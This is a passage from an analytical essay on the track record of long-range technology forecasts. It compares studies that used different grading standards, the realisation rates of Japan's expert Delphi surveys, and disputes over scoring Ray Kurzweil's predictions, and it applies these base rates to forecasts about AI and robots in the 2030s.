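| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

The figures in the last column are probably all too high, because they are calculated as if every event eventually happens, and many of these had not. But the figures triple as the forecast range grows from ten years to thirty, while the success rate stays flat. The forecasters were therefore less precise at long range, but their success rate didn't fall because the window for counting a forecast as correct was wider.

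Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method did better than a random guess, which she put at 21% on average. She based this on a test of whether each method did worse than guessing, and took a lack of evidence that it did worse as proof that it did better. Most of the methods scored well above 21%, so the conclusion holds for them, but expert forecasts passed the test with a score of only 17%.

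Another finding was that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. This covers only the 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample whose events had happened, because the others had no actual date to compare. A forecast of 1995 for something that still hadn't arrived in 2018 was too early, but it was left out of the average. Forecasts were therefore probably too early more often than too late.

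### One panel from 1964

In the study, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. This gap may not mean that surveys of AI experts deserve only about a third as much trust as trend lines.

The expert figure is much too narrowly based for that, because almost all of it comes from one document, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964. They surveyed specialists, about half of them from outside RAND. The score is also uncertain, since different tables in Mullins's study give 9, 10 or 11 successes out of 61.

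The panel also predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, but soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942. Bryce's analysts suspected that they had misunderstood forecasts like this one, but they still recorded it as wrong by 42 years. The experts' dates were, on average, six years too late for the events that did happen, but most of the predicted events had not happened at all.

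The figure for trends has a similar weakness. It averages 19 successes out of 28 in a NASA study of space technology with 2 out of 10 in a United Nations study of agriculture. Forecasts from the same document share assumptions and tend to fail together, so 435 forecasts from 16 documents provide much less information than 435 independent ones would.

### A window wider than the decade

The 30% rule works poorly for claims about a decade because its window can be wider than the decade itself. A forecast made in 2014 that names 2035 has a horizon of 21 years, and 30% of that is 6.3 years. The forecast therefore counts as correct if the event comes between about 2029 and 2041, a window of almost 13 years. If the event came in 2041, "2035" would count as correct under the rule, even though "the 2030s" would be wrong. By Mullins's calculation, a forecast with this window would be right by luck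 alone 23% of the time.

A forecast made in 2026 for 2035 has a horizon of nine years and a window of less than six, from about 2032 to 2038. The chance of hitting that window by luck is 11%. So when two people name the same date, the one who spoke earlier faces a much easier test.

The wording of a forecast also matters, because Bryce treated "by" a year as meaning in that year. If someone says in 2026 that household robots will be ordinary by 2039, the window for a correct forecast runs from about 2035 to 2043. The forecast fails if the robots arrive in 2031, although an ordinary reader would call it correct. In Bryce's data, 12 forecasts with extreme errors were set aside before the statistical tests, and in nine of them the event came earlier than forecast. Five of those events had happened before the forecast was even made, including one in robotics that was forecast in 1975 for 1995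 but that the analysts dated to 1961.

The study's 35% is therefore the base rate for naming a date and being right to within 30% of the horizon. The rate should be higher for the claim that something will happen *by* 2039, since early arrivals count. For the claim that it will happen *in* the 2030s, the rate would have to be recalculated as the share of the old forecasts whose events fell within five years of the named date.

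### From a working prototype to a large market

The remaining studies differ most in how far a technology had to get before the graders passed it.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used the most lenient standard for counting a forecast as true. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their five sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. After leaving out statements that were too vague and merging similar ones, they had 81 forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, put it on sale, or used it in the field, even as an experiment. Graders could also give partial credit.

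The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. The figure rises to 89% if it includes forecasts that merely pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. Kott and Perconti chose the low bar deliberately because they wanted to measure progress in technology separately from politics, and whether an army buys a new weapon depends on whether it expects a war.

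Their results had the same split that Albright found. Forecasts about sensing, communication, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant whether or not a half-true forecast counted as a success.

The score is somewhat inflated. Where a source said that a technology might be possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote it as a plain statement that the technology would be available. This gives a cautious forecast full credit if the technology arrived, but it can also count the forecast as wrong if the technology didn't. The low standard for success has a larger effect, because a forecast of a robot scout vehicle counts as correct as soon as a working one exists, even if no army depends on it.

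Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, set a much higher bar, counting a technology as a success only if its annual sales exceeded $10 billion. Each year MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picks ten technologies that it expects to have a profound impact on the economy and on how people live and work. Funk took the 40 picks from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 and looked up how large their markets had become, mostly by 2015.

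Only four of the 40 picks passed (10%): data mining, control of power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. (Funk later gives the number as one, which contradicts his own table.) He was generous with two of the four, searching for "big data" instead of data mining and "smart grid" instead of power grid control. Another seven picks were too vague for him to find any market. With a threshold of $1 billion, 12 of the 40 would have passed (30%).

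Ten to fourteen years may also have been too short a time to judge the forecasts. The 2001 list included natural language processing, which had a market of $1–5 billion when Funk checked and later produced the chatbots of the 2020s. Funk answered this kind of objection by arguing that a forecast isn't useful to most people if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true.

Funk also counted the technologies the magazine had missed, which almost no other study does. Eight technologies that took off after 2003 had passed $10 billion by 2015 without appearing on the list, including smartphones, at $400 billion, and cloud computing, at $175 billion. Funk blamed the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who think in terms of scientific fields rather than products. The 2030s could likewise bring a turning point that nobody has predicted, but that would not make the existing forecasts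 correct.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, looked further back, at predictions Americans made in those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself, which matters here because a turning point is an effect.

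An earlier study by the firm that became Bryce, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013, covered only technology. It included 300 forecasts by Mullins's count and used the same 30% rule. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. The same rule later gave 33–36% for long horizons, so the choice of documents can apparently more than double the success rate. The samples differ because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their rigour.

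| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or in the process | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or lower from a panel of eight | About 45%; computers and communication about 80% |
| Hines | The same 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000, in one grader's view | 49%, with another 25% close |
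| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years; 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects, from 16 documents | Within 30% of the horizon, or within the stated range | 35%; technology 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere, with part credit | Average 0.76 |
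| Funk | 40 picks by a magazine, 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |

### The forecasts that nobody could grade

Any of these rates may be skewed by the forecasts left out of it. In the Bryce study, 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts remained unsettled because the analysts ran out of time or could not find enough information. If all of them had failed, the success rate would be 20%. If all had succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the headline figure of 35% is reliable only if the unsettled forecasts succeeded about as often as the settled ones.

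The forecasts missing from these studies may include more than their share of failures, because an event that happened usually leaves a record, while showing that something never happened anywhere takes a long search. Such studies also tend to drop vague forecasts. Funk kept seven ungradable picks in his total of 40, and removing them would have raised his success rate from 10% to 12%. The most sweeping claims about the 2030s are the vaguest, so studies like these would mostly have excluded them.

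### Easy forecasts

A list can also score well because its forecasts were safe. One forecast in the Bryce data was that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 forecasts proved correct after 30 years, but half of the 18 were predictions that something would *not* happen.

Measuring skill requires knowing how likely informed people thought each item was at the time. Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody asked a panel in 1967 how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations was. Without such estimates, we can't tell whether "pervasive business use of computers" was a bold forecast or an obvious one. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says more broadly that the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues and by Kott and Perconti share many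 of the same limitations. An ideal experiment would collect forecasts made by several methods and check them against what happened, but the first results would take at least ten years.

For someone judging a single prediction, the mixture of easy and hard items is a bigger problem than the lack of a skill measure. If half the predictions on a list are safe bets that nearly all come true and half are long shots that nearly all fail, the list's base rate is about 50%, which is wrong for every item.

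### Choosing a narrower class

A list of inventions is a poor reference class for one transforming event because most of the items are modest devices or steady growth in some quantity. Many could come true without anyone outside the industry noticing. For AI to take over most paid tasks, several hard steps would have to succeed in turn. The systems would have to work, employers would have to be able to afford them, and the systems would have to change how most people work.

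A reference class can also be too narrow to be informative. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI are the closest match to a new one, but as long as nobody has built human-level AI, all the expired forecasts, such as Armstrong and Sotala's 15, are bound to be failures.

A better class, in between these, would contain forecasts that a named technology, not yet in ordinary use, would change most people's work or daily life by a stated date 10 to 25 years away. One could build it from the lists above by selecting the items that fit before looking up their outcomes, then grading each on wide use instead of first demonstration. From Kahn and Wiener's list, the business use of computers would count as a success, and long-term human hibernation would count as a failure if anyone had expected it to become common. Nobody has published a score for such a class, so for now one has to work from the nearest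 available rates.

The base rates differ a good deal between the three earlier claims about computers, robots and AI. The claim about the price of computing power extends a measured trend in the field where forecasters have done best. Albright's 80% is the most favourable comparison, and Mullins's 48% for trend forecasts is more cautious because it also requires the right date. The claim about household robots concerns a physical machine in half of all homes. Albright's figure of under half for fields other than computing is about the highest reasonable starting point, and Funk's 10% is based on a test closer to what the claim requires.

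The AI claim is the hardest to assign a base rate. Although AI is software, a starting figure between Funk's 10% and Mullins's 37% for technology seems more reasonable than the 80% for computer forecasts, at least until evidence about AI itself justifies changing it. The computer forecasts that came true in 2000 mostly needed only cheaper and faster equipment, and the equipment Moravec forecast in 1988 arrived on time without the intelligence. The AI claim is also about an effect on work, which is the kind of prediction that Wise found people make worst.

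## Finding a base rate in Japan's expert panels

About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked large groups of specialists when they expect particular technologies to arrive. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), Japan is the only country to have run such surveys without interruption. Japan's surveys are the longest record of expert consensus that anyone can score, and are much broader than the 1964 RAND panel behind most of Mullins's figure for expert opinion.

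Yokoo found that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys have come about. That is twice Mullins's 35%, but the two rates measure different things. Many of the topics in Yokoo's 70% came about only in part, and nobody checked whether they did so on time.

### From a topic to a date

The surveys use the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run them since the fifth survey in 1992. The tenth, held in September and October 2014, is a good one to follow closely because *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) compares its two rounds in detail.

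Committees of specialists chose 932 topics in eight fields. Each topic was an advance that might arrive by 2050. In the first round, 4,309 experts answered online questions about the topics in their own areas. They rated how well they knew each topic and skipped any they knew nothing about. For the rest, they chose one of four answers: it had already arrived, it would arrive, it would never arrive, or they didn't know. Those who said it would arrive also named a year.

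Each topic had two such questions. "Technical realisation" meant that the technology worked somewhere in the world, even if only in a laboratory demonstration that it could be developed. "Social realisation" meant that people in Japan could use it as a product or service, or that its use was spreading. The second definition covers both a first sale and wide use.

NISTEP used the median of the experts' years as the group's forecast, and the first and third quartiles to show the spread. In the second round, it showed the experts these results and asked them to reconsider their answers, and 1,933 replied.

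The median covers only the people who named a year. Suppose 100 experts answer, 70 name a year and 30 say "never". Half of the 70 expect the technology by the published date, but that is only 35 of the 100.

### What the second round changes

Feedback brings the experts' answers closer together. Between the two rounds of the 2014 survey, the spread of dates for social realisation narrowed for 57% of topics and widened for 9%. The spread was typically ten years or more in the first round, and the most common spread in the second was five years. The median dates changed less. About seven in ten stayed within a year of their first-round value, and most of the others moved later, often by two or three years.

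Fewer than half of the experts answered again, so some of this change could reflect which experts did. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore also tracked the people who answered twice. For social realisation, these experts kept 82% of their dates, moved 13% of them towards the group's most common answer and moved about 5% away from it. Early dates tended to move later, while dates after 2030 tended to move earlier, often by five or ten years.

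The experts had about a month between rounds, too short for much new evidence to appear. A narrow spread in the second round therefore shows mainly that they had seen one another's answers, and isn't a sign that the date is reliable.

Convergence can also hide minority views that turn out to be right. A few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents wrote that such materials might come soon, but the group's combined answer did not reflect their view. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. NISTEP used the first-round answers as the main results of the 2014 survey to keep such minority views. Yokoo and Koshiba consider those answers slightly optimistic.

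The dates are less exact than they look. In the first round in 2014, the median date for technical realisation was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics (65%). Experts evidently prefer round years, as do people who make public predictions.

### Seventy per cent, much of it partial

In 2009, at the time of the ninth survey, twelve panels graded the topics from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. A topic was partially realised if some of what it described had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others.

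The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* lists separately the grades as they stood about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
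| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The last two figures for 1977 come from NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997). The Institute's chart has 63% and 16% instead. Since 63% is NISTEP's total for full and partial realisation, the Institute probably entered it as the partial share by mistake.

Full realisation fell from 28% to 10%, while the combined rate stayed between 63% and 71%. The topics also changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that experts became worse at forecasting. Short-range topics made up 24% of the 1971 survey but less than 2% of the 1992 survey. The share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, and graders often called these partially realised because use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge.

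Partial realisation could also mean very little. In 1992, experts predicted that researchers would develop AI imitating the brain's thought processes by 2017. The graders judged that this had partially happened by the end of 2009. They gave the same grade to space tourism around the Earth, which the experts had expected in 2016. By that standard, a few early examples could count as a success for almost any prediction about the 2030s. The rate for full realisation is therefore the closer comparison for a turning point.

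A later assessment, the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), also found that about 70% of topics had been fully or partly realised. It covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, the last of which dates from 2001. Researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, sent doubtful cases to a network of experts, and had experienced specialists settle the final grades. The only topics included from the fifth survey were 147 that earlier graders had judged unrealised, so the rate for all three surveys in full would be higher.

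### How many arrived on time

Yokoo's graders didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something happened. A topic that experts in 1971 expected by 1983 would count as a success even if it arrived in 2008. The 70% is therefore the share of topics that happened at any time within about 17 to 38 years of the forecast.

The sixth survey comes closest to providing an on-time rate. In 1996, NISTEP's graders checked the first two surveys and grouped all the topics by the date the experts had given. The table merges some of the earliest and latest groups.

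| Date given by the experts | 1971 survey: topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partially | 1977 survey: topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partially |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 or earlier | 241 | 38% | 77% | 15 | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% | 217 | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% | 239 | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% | 130 | 7% | 30% |
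| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% | 55 | 2% | 18% |

The row for 1991–1995 is the most useful because its topics were due only one to five years before the check. Of the topics the 1977 experts predicted for those years, 14 to 18 years ahead, 16% had fully arrived by the check. The figure was 9% for the 1971 experts, who were predicting 20 to 24 years ahead. These rates include topics that arrived early and some that arrived a few years late, so the share that arrived close to the predicted year must be lower.

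The experts were better at ordering the topics. Topics they gave later dates were less likely to have arrived by 1996. But the 1971 topics dated 1991–1995 had fully arrived no more often than those dated 1996–2000.

All the topics due by 1995 are a better comparison for a claim that something will happen *by* a certain year. By 1996, about 26% of those from the 1971 survey had been fully realized, and 64% at least partly. For the 1977 survey, the figures were about 22% and 63%. Many of these topics had passed their due dates at least ten years earlier, and the extra time made success easier.

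Of the topics for which at least 30% of experts answered "never", only 19% of those from 1971 and 10% of those from 1977 had even partially arrived. Anyone using a median date from one of these surveys should also check the share of "never" answers.

### Computing did well, transport and energy badly

The same check showed large differences between fields, especially in full realisation.

| Field | 1971 survey: fully realised | At least partially | 1977 survey: fully realised | At least partially |
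| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| Health and medical care | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Transport | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| All fields | 26% | 64% | 21% | 63% |

Information topics, which include computing and communication, were fully realised more often than average, but their combined rate was about average. Yokoo found much the same pattern across all five surveys, with computing and communication high on full realisation, and transport and energy low on both measures. This agrees with Albright's finding that forecasts about computers did best. But it may not hold for every kind of computing. In the 1977 survey, only 4% of topics were fully realised in a field that NISTEP translates as "software science". Yokoo translates it as "soft science", so it may have covered much more than computer programs.

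When a topic failed, the graders most often blamed technical problems. In medicine, these accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space.

In computing and communication, predictions more often went unrealised because of a rival technology. In the 1992 survey, experts predicted that by 2004 an international network of ISDN lines, a digital form of telephone line, would connect almost every country automatically. The graders marked this as unrealised because an alternative had appeared. A broader prediction that people would exchange data across the world would have been right. A forecast about AI in the 2030s can fail in the same way if it names a particular method.

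Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with the technology. The 1971 survey included the forecast that computers would take over most judgement work, such as granting permits and licences. This still hadn't happened by 1996, and the graders blamed social problems. The forecast is one of the old topics closest to the claim that AI will take over most paid tasks.

### A date that kept moving

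Repeated surveys show what happens to a predicted date as it approaches. The clearest example is the prevention of cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body.

| Survey | Date for preventing metastasis |
| --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |
| 2009 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general clinical use |

The later surveys in the table, up to 1992, give two dates because the topic appeared in two fields and different experts answered in each. Between 1977 and 1992, the earlier date moved 14 years later, so the goal stayed about as far away. Yokoo notes that the surveys' dates are normally 15 to 20 years ahead, which overlaps with the 16 to 25 years common in public predictions of human-level AI.

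The wording of a topic can also change between surveys, so checking whether a date has slipped means comparing the descriptions as well as the years. The forecast date for large amorphous silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% was 1998 in the 1987 survey and 2004 in the 1992 survey. By 2009 the topic no longer specified the material, and the date was 2019.

Other predicted dates were too late. About 20 years after each survey, 20–30% of the topics whose predicted dates were still in the future had already come about at least partly. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had predicted dates after 2010, and 29 of them had come about at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two such topics had.

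### Dates for AI in the 2030s

The eleventh survey, in 2019, covered 702 topics. The Institute for Future Technology's *Research on Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Forecasting* (2020) reports that 5,352 researchers and engineers answered the second round. The most common forecast period was 2026–2030 for technical realisation and 2031–2035 for social realisation, though many other topics were forecast to reach social realisation in 2026–2030.

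Those figures cover every field, including medicine, farming and construction. In 2019, the years 2031–2035 were 12 to 16 years away, and experts in surveys of this kind date many topics about that far ahead. An early-2030s date for an AI topic is therefore in line with the other topics, and is not evidence that the experts saw the decade as special for AI.

The Engineering Academy of Japan (EAJ, 2022) listed the survey's social-realisation dates for topics related to AI. They include:

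| Topic | Social realisation |
| --- | --- |
| Opening up data from many different organisations | 2029 |
| AI control of systems in the physical world | 2030 |
| Infrastructure control that links computers and physical equipment | 2030 |
| Self-sufficient infrastructure | 2030 |
| Sensors for infectious disease | 2031 |
| Automatic measurement of well-being | 2031 |
| Cars that drive themselves under all conditions (level 5) | 2034 |
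| Social agreement on the relationship between people and AI | 2035 |
| Design methods for self-sufficient urban areas | 2038 |

Eight of the nine dates fall in the 2030s, but three of those are 2030 itself and would fall outside the decade if they were one year earlier. The self-driving car is the closest of the nine to a robot. None concerns household robots or the price of computing power, and none would amount to AI taking over most work.

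The single years also look more precise than the experts' answers. According to MEXT, the ministry that oversees NISTEP, experts in 2019 chose five-year periods such as 2031–2035 for technical realisation. If the question on social realisation used the same periods, NISTEP must have calculated single years such as 2034 from those five-year answers.

The twelfth survey, held in 2024, covers the period to 2055. Koiwai (2026) reports in *Living Together Across Boundaries* that it included about 836 topics and more than 4,700 experts. Its AI questions are much closer to a turning point. *Trends in Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) lists topics on general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, and on AI that creates jobs and halves working hours. It gives them importance scores of 79 and 86, but no dates. NISTEP published the full results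 in May 2025, and those should take priority over the 2019 dates wherever the topics match.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa also counted the topics in each survey that mention AI, and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in the ninth survey, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth. They link the rises to waves of enthusiasm for AI. The committees can ask only about what they think of, so the ninth survey has no forecasts labelled as AI to score, although the next boom was about to begin.

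### Applying the record to a 2030s date

The median date for level 5 cars was 2034, which seems to imply an even chance by then, at least among the experts who named a year. That date was 15 years ahead. Of the topics that the 1977 survey placed 14 to 18 years ahead, only 16% had fully arrived one to five years after they were due, and transport topics did worse than average. A reasonable starting estimate for such cars being in ordinary use in Japan by the late 2030s is therefore well below 50%, to be adjusted for how self-driving has developed since 2019.

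The starting figure should be higher for an AI topic with the same horizon. Information topics in the 1977 survey were fully realised about twice as often as the average topic, and doubling 16% gives roughly a third. This estimate is crude because it assumes that information topics had the same advantage at every horizon. The claim that AI will take over most paid tasks by the end of 2039 is also harder to fulfil than a typical information topic was, so before considering evidence about AI itself, a third is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

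## Scoring individual futurists

Predictions about the 2030s often come with a claim about the forecaster's accuracy, such as that Ray Kurzweil has been right 86% of the time. Estimates of his accuracy range from 3% to 94%, mostly because people scored his predictions differently. A reliable figure would be a better guide to his next prediction than a base rate taken from other people's forecasts.

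### Kurzweil's own marks

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The correct and essentially correct predictions together made up 127 of the 147, or 86%. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he marked 102 of 108 predictions (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

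Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if the event was likely to happen within the next year or two. He defended this with the plot of his own film, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He conceded that Kapor would then win their bet, but argued that his own vision of the future would still be essentially right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the event is impossible, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether something will happen by 2039. Counting the near misses raises his score by only 8 percentage points, from 78% to 86%.

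Other futurists have rated their own forecasts highly. Hines, who regraded Kahn and Wiener's list, reported in *more on technological forecasting accuracy* that 66% of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% were essentially correct.

### Volunteers mark the same chapter

Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say that they couldn't decide. He thought Kurzweil had fitted many of the predictions to a round ten years, so he let the volunteers accept predictions that had come true by the end of 2011. Nine volunteers gave 531 marks, about three per statement.

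Armstrong published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Of the marks, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia gave harsher marks, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, but that even 30% was much better than chance. Several readers asked what the chance rate was, but nobody had a way to calculate it.

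Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Following the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the volunteers again used a five-point scale and a random order. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the marks were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all marked false, including predictions of fully convincing artificial touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images. The statement with the best average mark was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

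### Different marks for the same words

Dan Luu published a much less favourable review in 2022. He took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded those whose predictions were concrete enough to mark. For Kurzweil, he used Wikipedia's list of predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019, because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list to support the 86% figure. Luu judged each prediction as written and passed 4 out of 59, or 7%. Including a few doubtful cases that he left out would have raised the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

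One prediction for 2009 shows how the graders came to differ so much. It begins "Cables are disappearing" and goes on to say that printers, displays and other devices communicate wirelessly. Kurzweil marked it correct because more devices had become wireless and he had never claimed that cables would be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. Armstrong, whose own office was full of cables, called it weakly true in a trial of ten predictions. They Disagreed although they knew much the same facts, because "disappearing" can describe the start of a process or its last stage.

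Another prediction was that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. Kurzweil marked it correct, citing products from Brother and NEC and the US Army's use of similar displays. Luu marked it wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so use by a few specialists could not make the prediction correct. They disagreed about what stage a technology must reach for a prediction to count as correct.

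Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. Neural networks were, and they are the basis of today's AI, but genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, had not caught on in the same way. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that people would have dismissed the prediction in 1999, and counted it among those that had come true. Luu marked it wrong, under a rule that gives no credit for a half-correct statement, even when the correct half was the most useful prediction on the list. A more lenient rule would let forecasters gain credit by adding more guesses to each sentence.

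The score also depends on how graders divide the text. Separate counts of the predictions in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 gave totals of 108, 147 and 172. In one passage, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This failed as a single prediction, but splitting it in two would produce one failure and one success, and the success would only be for predicting that local roads would stay as they were.

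### What comes from the data and what from the standard

| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Credit for partial success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | Near misses in time count | 86% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | "Weakly true" counts | 42% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* | The same chapter | Youtopia volunteers | "Weakly true" counts | 30% |
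| Slashdot, on Armstrong's second grading | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | "Weakly true" counts | 24% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985–2019 | Luu | Almost none | 7% |

Kurzweil and both groups of volunteers graded the same chapter, so the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% and 30% comes from who graded it and what standard they used. Armstrong's volunteers read words such as "common" and "used" more strictly than Kurzweil did. Leniency about dates can't explain the gap, because the volunteers also had two extra years.

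The drop to 24% for 2019 probably comes mainly from the predictions themselves, which looked twice as far ahead and included many wrong ones about virtual reality. Armstrong used the same scale both times, though the new volunteers may have been stricter.

Luu's 7% reflects both the predictions he scored and the standard he applied. His list included the weak predictions for 2019, and he used Wikipedia's wording, which sometimes changed the meaning. In the book, computers "range from" rings, pins and credit cards up to the size of a thin book, whereas on Wikipedia people use computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu marked that prediction wrong because only the part about books was true. He also left several predictions about nanotechnology and flying vehicles unchecked because he thought Kurzweil's accuracy was too low for them to matter. That is a poor reason, since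 the exercise was meant to measure Kurzweil's accuracy.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the same ratings

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Armstrong's results in a 2022 essay called *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He described Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes. Luu explains that Karnofsky compared the number of true and weakly true marks with the number of false and weakly false ones. For 2019, those numbers were 24 and 67, so 26% of these marks were true or weakly true.

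Luu objected that these are shares of marks, not of predictions. He found that only three of the 105 predictions (about 3%) had an average mark that rounded to "true". The same ratings therefore give 3%, 12%, 24% or 26%, depending on how one adds them up.

Luu is right that 12% of marks is not the same as 12% of predictions, but his 3% is also flawed, because averaging pulls results towards the middle. A prediction rounds to "true" only if nearly everyone marks it true or weakly true. Only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) round to "false" by the same method, although 52% of the marks were false. Another 70 fall in between.

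He also objected that volunteers could skip predictions, which might distort the totals. This matters little for 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers marked everything. It is a bigger worry for 2009, when the nine volunteers gave only about a third of the possible marks. However, averaging by volunteer instead of by mark made very little difference.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky also relied on a study by Arb Research, a research consultancy, of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb sorted the predictions into "unambiguously right", "unambiguously wrong" and "ambiguous or near miss". It reviewed its own ratings and offered a bounty to anyone who found a mistake, precautions that Armstrong had not taken.

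Karnofsky left the middle category out of his calculation, while Luu left out only the ambiguous predictions and counted near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 30 were right, 30 were wrong, 20 were ambiguous and 20 were near misses. Karnofsky's rule gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, and Luu's gives 30 out of 80, or 38%. Luu found that applying his rule to Arb's data lowered the scores substantially, but that all three writers still did much better than the futurists he had graded himself.

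Some of that advantage may come from vague wording. Arb noted that the predictions were usually very vague and almost never named a year and a measurable result. One passage it marked unambiguously right is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Another says that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu would not have graded either passage, because no outcome could have made it false.

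Karnofsky wanted to know whether to trust today's long-range forecasts. He argued that if past futurists did fine with casual predictions, researchers who spend thousands of hours on a question, train themselves in forecasting and state probabilities should do better. Luu replied that scores for vague statements don't support confidence in precise ones, and that adding a probability to weak reasoning doesn't strengthen it. On the evidence, "fine" is a defensible description of how often those futurists and Kurzweil anticipated the general direction of change, but it is too generous for how often events happened by the dates they gave.

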